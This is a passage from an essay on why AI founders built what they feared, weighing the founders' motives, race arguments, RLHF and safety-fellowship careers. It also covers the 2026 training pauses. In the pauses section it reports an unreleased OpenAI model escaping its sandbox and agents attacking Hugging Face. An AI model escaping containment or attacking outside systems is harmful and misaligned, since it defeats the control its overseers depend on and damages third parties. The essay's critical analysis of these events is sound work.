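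Tallinn's role at DeepMind was smaller than people often suppose. In a correction under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently posted by Tallinn, he wrote that he wasn't in the first round of funding, that his fund joined the next two, and that it ended up with about 1% of the company. With a stake that small, he could talk to the founders but couldn't make them do anything. He now says "Plan A failed", and complains that people in the industry are privately concerned but publicly try to avoid any steps that would address the problem.

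Elon Musk gave a similar reason for investing in DeepMind. In a 2014 television interview transcribed in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, he said he wasn't after a return and wanted to "keep an eye on" AI because it might have a dangerous outcome. He mentioned the *Terminator* films and said people should try to make sure the outcomes were good, as Fortune (2017) later reported.

Musk's interest in AI seems to have started when he told Hassabis that a Mars colony would protect humanity if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that AI could follow people there. Business Insider's *Elon Musk invested in Deep Mind* (2023), summarizing a *New York Times* account, says that Musk then invested. In Mallaby's version, Musk said after a long silence that he thought he wanted to do AI too, and he later tried to buy the company. Both versions are second-hand, but in both Musk heard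 how dangerous AI could be and responded by putting money into it. Hassabis was raising money for his AI company, so his warning also served as a sales pitch.

Google bought DeepMind in early 2014. TBPN Digest lists two safety conditions of the sale, a ban on weapons applications and an independent committee to oversee AGI, and adds that Mallaby admits Hassabis has not fully kept the military commitment. Facebook had offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg seemed just as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing, which suggested to Hassabis that Zuckerberg didn't understand how important AI was. Giving up the extra money mainly shows that Hassabis sincerely believed in AI's power. He also rejected Musk, who talked about the danger more than anyone, because Musk didn't have enough computers.

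### Altman's email and the start of OpenAI

Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, publicly accepted that AI was dangerous before he co-founded OpenAI. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He ranked it above other threats but gave no probability, so he could still have thought disaster was fairly unlikely.

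Three months later, on 25 May, Altman emailed Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from court records. Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world, and startup-like pay for the people working on it.

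This is the competition frame, and it leaves a gap in the argument. If nobody can stop AI, somebody will build it, but a new group wouldn't necessarily build it more safely than Google. Altman's nonprofit addressed who would own the technology and profit from it, but not the threat he had described on his blog, which was a system that its owners couldn't control.

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan in June. The Decoder reports that the mission would be to create the first general AI, and Altman wrote that safety should be a first-class requirement. He also had a letter about regulation ready to publish, but Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that he wanted to hold it until the lab was under way. He could then present it as something he had been thinking about "now that we are doing this", and he expected more people to support it. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

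The letter about constraints came after the lab. This delay can be read as tactical, since such a letter carries more weight from someone the constraints would bind. But an outsider who thought AI was the greatest threat to humanity might also have wanted rules before starting another project.

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Lichtenberg (2023) writes in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that they made it a nonprofit because they feared Google's purchase of DeepMind might lead to a monopoly. In a launch interview that Emerj quotes, Altman said that oversight would "start just with Elon and me". Musk planned to visit once a week to check whether the researchers were close to something dangerous.

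Hassabis regarded the new lab as a betrayal. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, and in Mallaby's account they used what they heard there to set up a competitor. The safety meeting thus helped to end the single project that Hassabis was counting on.

### Which danger OpenAI's founders feared

Musk's emails are mostly about who would control AI. In 2016 he wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also quotes Musk's OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever recalling his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". They were objecting that Musk was asking for similar power over OpenAI.

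Spreading AI helps if the problem is a monopoly, but it makes a disaster more likely if nobody can control such systems. Musk said at the launch that OpenAI wanted AI to be widespread. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, written in response to the launch, describes an imaginary world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. Elites there send every household the instructions so that no country can have a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins.

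Yudkowsky made the same complaint about OpenAI's origins. He said OpenAI came out of a conference on what to do about the risk of an AI disaster, apparently one that Musk attended in 2015. He thought the founders had prepared for secret elites getting hold of AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely. His account comes from Quotewise, a collection of quotations, and is his own reconstruction, so it is weak evidence about what anyone at the conference thought.

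OpenAI's founders understood the danger claim, as their emails show. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages released through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's replies to it. In January 2016 Musk's colleagues discussed the same essay about openness. Sutskever, the lab's chief scientist, accurately restated its argument that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

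At least two of OpenAI's founders understood the danger that openness could pose, and still used openness to attract staff. Musk had also argued with Google's co-founder Larry Page about whether it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, which is a fear about AI itself. The argument that AI is dangerous had reached these founders, but it had less influence on how they set up their company than their fear of Google did.

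The lawsuit's emails have a weakness as evidence, since each side had reasons to publicize the ones that embarrassed the other. OpenAI published a message in which Musk, a month before the launch, called the nonprofit structure less than optimal and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. The email helps OpenAI in court because Musk accuses it of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. But the email is real, and it makes his objection to profit look less firm than his later complaints do.

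A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* had concluded from leaked emails by people in similar situations that nobody at the top ever discusses such decisions properly, and that people who bring up ethics are usually excluded. Another commenter thought this overstated, since Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the danger. Neither having read the book nor emails from other companies can show how well OpenAI's founders reasoned. Their own emails can't settle it either, because people decide many things in conversation and a court collects only what they wrote down.

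### Altman's credit and Yudkowsky's regret

In early 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and being "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

If the post was sincere, it is the most direct testimony that a warning led someone to build AI, though it doesn't specify which part of the warning had that effect. Bostrom's attention hazard would predict that a warning gets people interested. The decision to start OpenAI fits the race argument better, because Altman reasoned in his email from the premise that nobody could stop AI. Both explanations are compatible with him believing that AI was dangerous.

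*Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted press article, suggests that Altman may have been trolling when he wrote the post. He knew that Yudkowsky thought OpenAI was a catastrophe, and the post presents the company as a result of Yudkowsky's work. About three weeks later, Altman published a selfie with Yudkowsky, and TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) calls the two an unlikely pair.

Yudkowsky's regret is better documented than his influence. He said on a podcast in 2023 that after OpenAI's launch he had cried by himself late at night and thought, "so this is what humanity will elect to do". According to Big Think, he later told the journalist Ezra Klein that he realized on the day of the launch that humanity probably wouldn't survive. Both statements express grief about what other people did. He doesn't say in either that he should have kept quiet or shouldn't have introduced Hassabis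 to Thiel.

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had aimed to work out how to build a safe AGI, which left listeners free to think that they might be the ones to do it. By 2023 he was urging people not to build powerful AI at all, and had called for an international halt that governments would enforce with airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary. Listeners can still ignore that message, but it is much harder to mistake for encouragement to build AGI.

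### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had seen AI's power in their own work, so they had little need to hear about it from campaigners. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started the company in 2021. Some of them had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had watched language models improve steadily as they grew. Amodei has said that this convinced his group that models would keep getting better with more computing power, with hardly any limit in sight, and that size alone wouldn't give a model good values, so something else was needed. He has also said that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people one trusts.

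Those are the capability claim and a large part of the danger claim, and Amodei had been working on the danger claim for years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on which he was a lead author while at Google, describes how machine learning systems can go wrong by accident. In 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10% to 25%. An estimate that high counts against both motivated rejection and difficulty as explanations.

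In March 2023, Anthropic explained why it was building powerful models. It argued that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models because many safety problems appear only in very capable systems, and methods that work on small models may fail on large ones. Anthropic has also called its position a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that position to others. It acknowledged that building these models could speed up the development it feared.

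The first reason is a version of Legg's reply to the Singularity Institute, that one can't make a system safe without knowing what it will be like. It was more persuasive by 2021, because researchers could point to the systems in question. But it supports having access to an advanced model, and doesn't by itself show that a safety researcher must train one, sell it and compete to have the best. A company needs revenue to pay for the next model, and the case for seeking that revenue depends mostly on the second reason.

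Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022 but held off releasing it, partly to avoid starting a race. According to the *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. If so, Anthropic's caution achieved little, because having a capable rival was enough to make OpenAI hurry. Hassabis told Mallaby afterwards that this was war, and that OpenAI had parked its tanks on his lawn.

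People who feared AI, including Tallinn and Hassabis, kept investing in the new company, Anthropic. Hassabis's early investment wasn't public until Sherwood News' *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind’s CEO and founder* reported it, citing the *Financial Times*. He may have wanted a careful rival to do well, but he has also invested in several other AI startups that colleagues founded, which looks more like ordinary investing.

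### "If not us, someone worse"

The founders of all three companies relied on some form of the argument that others would build AI less carefully. It isn't necessarily an excuse. Suppose that somebody will certainly build powerful AI. Write *q* for the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds it first, *c* for the chance if the new company does, and *s* for the chance that the new company gets there first. One more competitor may also make everyone hurry, so let *h* be the amount this adds to the danger whoever wins. Starting the company changes the chance of catastrophe by

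*h* − *s*(*q* − *c*).

If *q* is 20%, *c* is 10% and *s* is one in four, the company's greater care reduces the danger by 2.5 percentage points. If the extra haste adds one point, the founders were right to start. If it adds three, they have made a catastrophe slightly more likely, even though they are twice as careful as their rivals. These numbers are invented, but in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman an additional team can increase the danger, which is a reason to think that *h* isn't zero.

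A founder can therefore fully accept the danger claim and still reason in a biased way about the rest. The argument depends on how careful the founder thinks they are compared with other people, and on how likely they think they are to win. Both are beliefs about oneself, and experiments have found better evidence of wishful thinking in such beliefs than in beliefs about bad news in the world. Someone who wanted to build AI would not need to deny that it was dangerous, only to overestimate *q* − *c* and not think much about *h*.

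The history gives some grounds for suspicion. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more responsible than Google, which had accepted safety conditions when it bought DeepMind. Anthropic's founders then decided they could do better than OpenAI. Each group might have been right at the time, because a company can become less careful as it grows. But a founder in 2015 who expected to stay more careful than Google should have allowed for that in their own company. The *Book review* points out that Musk feared a large corporation would control AI, and has since merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

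The premise that nobody can stop AI also deserved more scrutiny than the two sentences Altman gave it in his email. He may have been right, since governments showed little interest in 2015 and a ban would have needed many countries to agree. But people who act on this premise help to make it true. The company leaders later said that competition prevented them from slowing down alone, and that competition came from one another's companies.

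### Whether the fear was real

Mallaby says that every early AI lab began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity. A cynic would reply that founders would say this anyway, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful, promising safety attracts idealistic staff, and a rival's recklessness gives investors a good reason to hurry.

Money is a poor explanation for the earliest decisions. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that in 2015 it was "kind of crazy" to expect any profit from AI, and that OpenAI's donors probably never expected to get their money back. The commenter thought Altman was already rich enough but might want power. Thiel's partners also doubted that DeepMind would make a profit, and asked Hassabis where its product was.

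Glory is a more plausible motive. Hassabis liked to tell Mallaby that DeepMind was "the new Manhattan Project", and that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing near its first office. Altman reportedly likes to mention that he shares a birthday with Robert Oppenheimer, although Mallaby never interviewed Altman and must have heard this from someone else. The Singularity Institute had hoped that AI researchers would follow the example of Joseph Rotblat, who left the bomb project. Hassabis and Altman instead compared themselves with scientists who stayed, and seem to have found the comparison flattering.

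The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was more candid about his motive than any of the founders. When he told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorize people, Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He believed AI was dangerous and didn't pretend that building it would reduce the danger. Some founders may have had the same motive while giving the usual arguments.

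Someone can also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous but think the danger is manageable. In NonZero Newsletter's interpretation, Altman expects researchers to find a way to keep superintelligence aligned, so he sees no contradiction in building it. In late 2022 he wrote that there would be "scary moments" on the way to AGI, but that the benefits could be so amazing that the challenges were worth overcoming. A person with this view accepts a weaker claim about the danger than Yudkowsky's, and might have reached it by fair reasoning.

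Ben Goertzel is a useful comparison because he openly rejected the danger claim. He was building AGI himself, had once been Legg's boss and was an adviser to the Singularity Institute. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he explained why the Institute's central argument didn't convince him. He accepted AI's power but not the danger as the Institute described it. He had been working on AGI long before he wrote this, so the argument didn't draw him to the field. He suffered no obvious consequences for his dissent, which suggests that an AGI builder in 2010 didn't have to profess fear to be respectable.

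| Person | Where the belief in AI's power came from | Danger they described | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Kurzweil's book | Extinction caused by AI; an arms race | Accepts both, builds to learn how to make it safe |
| Hassabis | Own interest since his teens | AI that people can't control; competing labs | Accepts both, builds first |
| Thiel | A contrarian bet | None that shaped the investment | Attention, at most |
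| Tallinn | Yudkowsky's arguments, probably | AI getting out of control quickly | Accepts both, pays builders in order to influence them |
| Musk | Hassabis and Bostrom, in part | AI replacing humanity; control by Google | Accepts both, builds first |
| Altman | Yudkowsky, by his own account | A threat to humanity in public; Google in private | Accepts both, builds first; perhaps attention too |
| Dario Amodei | Watching models improve | AI that nobody has made safe | Accepts both, builds first |
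| Goertzel | Own work on AGI | Rejects the Institute's version | Accepts only AI's power, but was already building |

None of the founders in the table is a clear case of selective persuasion. Altman comes closest, if his blog post was for show and the email shows what he really cared about. But the email is poor evidence for that, because Musk already feared AI. Altman had no need to persuade him of the danger, and people often leave out of an email what they already agree on.

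What founders said before they had anything to sell is better evidence of real fear than what they said later, and Legg and Amodei do well on that test. It would also help to compare what founders told people who worried about AI with what they told investors who didn't. If the fear was a pose, they should have expressed it more in public than in private. Tallinn reports the reverse, that people are concerned in private and resist action in public. This is evidence against the theory that fear is marketing, though it doesn't reflect well on the people he describes.

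The most informative evidence would be decisions that require founders to give something up. A founder who builds AI only because rivals are worse should be willing to say in advance what would make them stop, such as a rival adopting equally strict safeguards or a test showing that a model resists control. They should also support rules that bind their own company even when it is ahead, since a company that is behind gains from slowing the leader down. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as a steward of it. He hasn't stopped inventing, though he could reply that stopping alone would only give someone else the lead.

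## Safety-minded staff, and whether the warnings sped AI up

The founders hired many of their staff from the circles that were warning about AI. If AI risk arguments mostly persuade people of AI's power, a large share of the people who join the AI safety movement should end up in capabilities work. Available estimates of that share range from 1% to 11%, depending on who is counting and how. A small share could still matter a great deal if it included the people who did most to speed AI up.

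### Where people from safety programmes went

The best figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran until summer 2023. Seventy-two of the roughly 157 alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities.

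Two more people who worked on capabilities replied late. Adding them gives 3 out of 74, or 4%, which MATS considers misleading because the total leaves out other alumni who also replied late. According to MATS, one of the three was on Anthropic's team for pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities, and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third worked at an incubator with start-ups meant to improve safety.

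Alumni classified their own jobs, and those on safety teams at AI companies generally chose alignment. A critic who thinks that making a company's chatbot more obedient mainly helps to sell it would count some of those jobs as capabilities work. The people who didn't reply could also change the result. If one in ten of them worked on capabilities, the share of all alumni doing so would be about 6%.

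Later figures vary. An announcement inviting new applicants says that 80% of MATS alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded safety start-ups. Someone who evidently works for the programme said its career records show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities, which puts capabilities at about 11% of the two groups combined. An informal count, done quickly and partly with AI tools, found that about 30 (4.5%) of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

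The answer can change completely depending on how people distinguish AI safety organizations from frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced AI. In an analysis of a 2025 survey, MATS gives figures for 106 alumni which imply that 95% were at safety organizations and 81% at frontier labs, so at least three-quarters must be counted in both groups. The commentary on the same survey gives a lower figure for safety organizations, so neither percentage is very useful.

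A lack of job offers may also partly explain why so few work on capabilities. MATS followed up about 18 people who had stayed on for an extension of the spring 2024 programme. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had no job.

These figures leave out people like the friend in Karnofsky's story, who hears the argument and goes straight to an AI company. People who apply to a safety fellowship already take the danger seriously enough to spend months on it. Nobody has a list of everyone who heard the argument, so the share who now build AI is unknown.

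The surveys also can't show what alumni would have done otherwise. One told MATS that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and that they were less than 70% sure this was a good thing. Another had left a job as a machine learning engineer to attend. If that person would otherwise have stayed in the job, the programme took someone out of ordinary AI engineering.

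Defenders of such programmes argue that they would be worthwhile even if many alumni went into capabilities. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. Safety research grows by 50% and capabilities research by only 5%, so the ratio between them falls from 10:1 to 7:1. That is a good result if the ratio matters most, but it may not be if safety researchers need time more than colleagues, because the extra 500 capabilities researchers would leave them less time.

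Career advisers face the same problem. 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good with their careers, was still recommending in 2025 that talented engineers join Anthropic. Its job board listed only Anthropic roles with some connection to safety, but a company can move an engineer from safety to product work.

In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI and had support from safety funders, to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They have argued that full automation is inevitable and desirable. They come closer than anyone at MATS to accepting AI's power but not its danger, and they knew the arguments for both. But they had measured AI's progress for a living, so they hardly needed a risk argument to convince them that AI would be powerful.

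### Safety research that improved products

Someone can also speed AI up without leaving safety research. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict which output they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one rates highly.

Paul Christiano developed RLHF at OpenAI with Dario Amodei and others, and they published it in 2017. They were responding to one step in the argument that AI is dangerous, which is that people find it hard to specify a goal they would want an AI to pursue literally. With RLHF, people only have to recognize behaviour they like. The researchers first used it to teach simulated agents to do backflips and play Atari games, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

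RLHF turned out to be very useful commercially. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions, while one trained on people's preferences tends to answer it. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

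Christiano later defended the work, arguing that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can make progress on harder alignment problems. He also thought RLHF hadn't mattered much to companies' revenue so far, because simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable. He thought avoiding RLHF would have made people underestimate AI for longer, which would slow progress at first but make it faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

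That last argument is about what AI researchers call an overhang. While AI develops slowly, chips keep getting cheaper, so anyone who later decides to invest heavily can advance very quickly. Christiano guessed that if AI had progressed more slowly in the late 2010s, the harm from the overhang would have outweighed the benefit of all the extra work safety researchers could have done.

Critics reply that using more chips also leads manufacturers to make more of them. Microsoft built more data centres as OpenAI's needs grew, and Nvidia increased chip production. Sam Altman later looked for investors in new chip factories, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to use up a surplus. A company that didn't care about safety could also use the overhang argument to justify moving as fast as possible.

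Some critics say that RLHF fixed only superficial problems, which companies would have fixed anyway because customers and regulators wanted them to. But if other companies would soon have developed something similar, safety researchers deserve little blame for speeding up AI and little credit for making it safer. To condemn RLHF, a critic needs to argue that safety researchers made it arrive much earlier and that its early arrival did little for safety.

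The case that RLHF sped AI up indirectly is stronger. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei wanted to try it on a language model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values, but the models of 2018 weren't good enough. He therefore worked with Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1, and safety researchers, who had a sincere safety reason for doing capabilities work, helped to train larger and larger versions.

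Christiano's view of the danger has not softened. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. This is compatible with his defence of RLHF, since someone can think that an extra year was worth little in 2018, when nobody had a dangerous system to study, and is worth a great deal now.

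### Whether safety-minded people brought powerful AI closer

One critic from the AI safety movement went much further in 2025, calling Amodei and his colleagues "moderate accelerationists" who had sped AI up while giving flawed safety reasons for it. The critic warned readers that this wasn't a balanced analysis, but much of the evidence comes from Hao's reporting:

- In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an improved GPT-2. Gates had been the last holdout at Microsoft, which then invested $1 billion.
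- Amodei pressed OpenAI to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues wanted to grow the models more gradually. He hoped to gain a lead and use it to make the model safe before release, but OpenAI began selling access in June 2020.
- Amodei and several future co-founders of Anthropic published "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. This told competitors what to do next.
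- Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, moved to DeepMind in 2019 with a memo arguing for larger language models. DeepMind put more resources into them after GPT-3.

Google's leaders, Meta and the Chinese technology companies didn't commit fully until after ChatGPT. The critic therefore guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed, and that safety-minded researchers removed most of the obstacles.

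Much of what OpenAI used didn't come from safety-minded people, though. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind all of these models. Nvidia had been improving its chips for years, and deep learning had been attracting more money and computing power since 2012. Within OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project possible. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged his colleagues at Google to pool their resources for one giant model.

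Language models would quite likely have taken off later without OpenAI, but there is little evidence about how much later. Other companies' hesitation is a poor guide to the length of the delay, because they could wait while OpenAI funded the experiment. If OpenAI hadn't existed, Dean might have had a harder time persuading Google, or Google might have seen an opportunity that nobody else was taking.

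Even an exact figure for ChatGPT wouldn't tell us how much sooner powerful AI will arrive. Suppose that AI progresses at a rate *a* before an investment boom and at a faster rate *b* after it. Starting the boom *t* years early brings later milestones forward by

*t* × (1 − *a*/*b*) years,

because AI would have kept improving during those years anyway, only more slowly. If OpenAI started the boom three years early and the boom doubled the rate of progress, powerful AI will arrive a year and a half sooner. If a later boom would have gone faster because chips had become cheaper, the difference is smaller still.

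Safety-minded people may also have sped AI up after entering the field for reasons unrelated to the warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would be the best way to speed up medical research, and that he came to understand the risks later. If he remembers correctly, he would probably have worked on AI even if nobody had warned about it. He might then have built the same models with less thought for safety.

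Altman's statement that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI doesn't settle the question either. Let *p* be the chance that Altman wouldn't have started OpenAI without Yudkowsky's warnings, *r* the chance that nobody else would have started something similar, and *D* the number of years that such a lab brings powerful AI forward. The expected acceleration from the warnings is *p* × *r* × *D*. If *p* and *r* are both one half and *D* is two years, the warnings brought powerful AI forward by an expected six months. Altman's statement is evidence about *p*, but he has no special knowledge of *r* or *D*.

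This calculation also omits people who heard the warnings and stayed away from AI, so founders' testimony is bound to make the warnings look more likely to start companies than to prevent them.

### Warnings as advertising

A warning could speed AI up without persuading any researcher if it made investors and customers think AI was more powerful. When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019 because people might misuse it, some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. Amodei complains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's warnings get the company accused of hype, "doomerism" and trying to shape regulation to suit itself.

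The largest investments had more to do with demonstrations than with warnings. Gates was unimpressed by OpenAI's game-playing and robotics, but changed his mind when he saw a language model that could summarize and answer questions. Google's leaders panicked about ChatGPT rather than the risk of extinction. In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, at a cost of a billion dollars over 18 months. It also suggested that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch. A company that can make such claims directly to investors doesn't need to suggest that its product is powerful by calling it dangerous.

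Warnings are better at attracting staff. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, so that those companies will copy the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It may well work, but it also means that a reputation for taking danger seriously helps Anthropic hire people to build powerful AI.

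A company that warns only for publicity should choose warnings that do its business little harm. The critic of 2025 thought Anthropic did this, because it said a lot about future job losses, which investors may hear as a promise of automation, and little about domestic surveillance while it was working with a defence contractor. Its record on regulation is mixed. In 2024 Anthropic opposed parts of a Californian bill that would have let the state penalize AI companies before any harm had occurred, and gave the bill lukewarm support after legislators changed it. In 2026 Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block both the release and the training of dangerous models. Such a power could hurt Anthropic's own business, which makes publicity a less likely motive, although Anthropic could gain if the same rules held back its rivals.

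In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is worried but notes that he isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf argues that a company's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, so only rules with serious penalties would work. This criticism is stronger than the charge that the warnings are advertising, because it doesn't depend on anyone being insincere.

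### The pauses of 2026

Safety-minded people may also help to slow AI down, even if they helped to speed it up. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI had improved its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but agents escaped again in September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the pause that followed.

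These pauses don't show that OpenAI's leaders had accepted the danger claim, since any company might stop after its software had broken into somebody else's. Anthropic's delay is better evidence. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

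One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have been doing other work anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

The delay probably won't do much to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might develop, estimated a median postponement of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company will know more when it trains the model. Amodei could still be right that six weeks is a long time in a race, since a delay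 can shrink a company's lead considerably while barely changing when the first dangerous system arrives.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated what effect these waiting periods would have if companies observed them for every model while AI was taking over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

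| Wait before using each new model for research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays add up over several generations of models, so the total can be longer than a single wait, but not by much, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had already compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand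 Canyon. After reading the second, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

These estimates all depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed, but they give a sense of scale. If safety-minded people brought powerful AI forward by even a month, Anthropic would need at least ten delays like this one to make up for it. However, a day of delay now may be worth more than a day in 2019, since researchers can use it to study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. The delay could also be worthwhile even if it only prevented someone from stealing the model.

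Safety staff have also had effects that are harder to measure in days. They test models before release and publish methods that other companies can use. One MATS alumnus said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wouldn't exist without the programme. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied the training of more capable models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own. This looks like Amodei's race to the top, though the British government had also asked leading companies for such policies before a summit. Anthropic later dropped a promise to define each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below.

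Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argues that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall. His claim that Anthropic's existence makes AI less risky is as hard to check as the critic's claim that it has made AI riskier. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him, which makes the commitment less useful.

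### Whether to leave

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time important people still at the company publicly agreed, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon described an atmosphere "almost of resignation" at Anthropic, in which people accepted the race and tried to do their own work as safely as they could. These people seem to have stayed even though they accepted that AI is both powerful and dangerous.

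The following month the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) published an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, telling those who truly prioritize safety that it was time to leave. He doesn't think the companies' safety work is slowing the AI race enough, and he rejects the argument that each company, or the United States, has to win because only it would use AI responsibly. In his view, no country or company is ready to build such systems safely.

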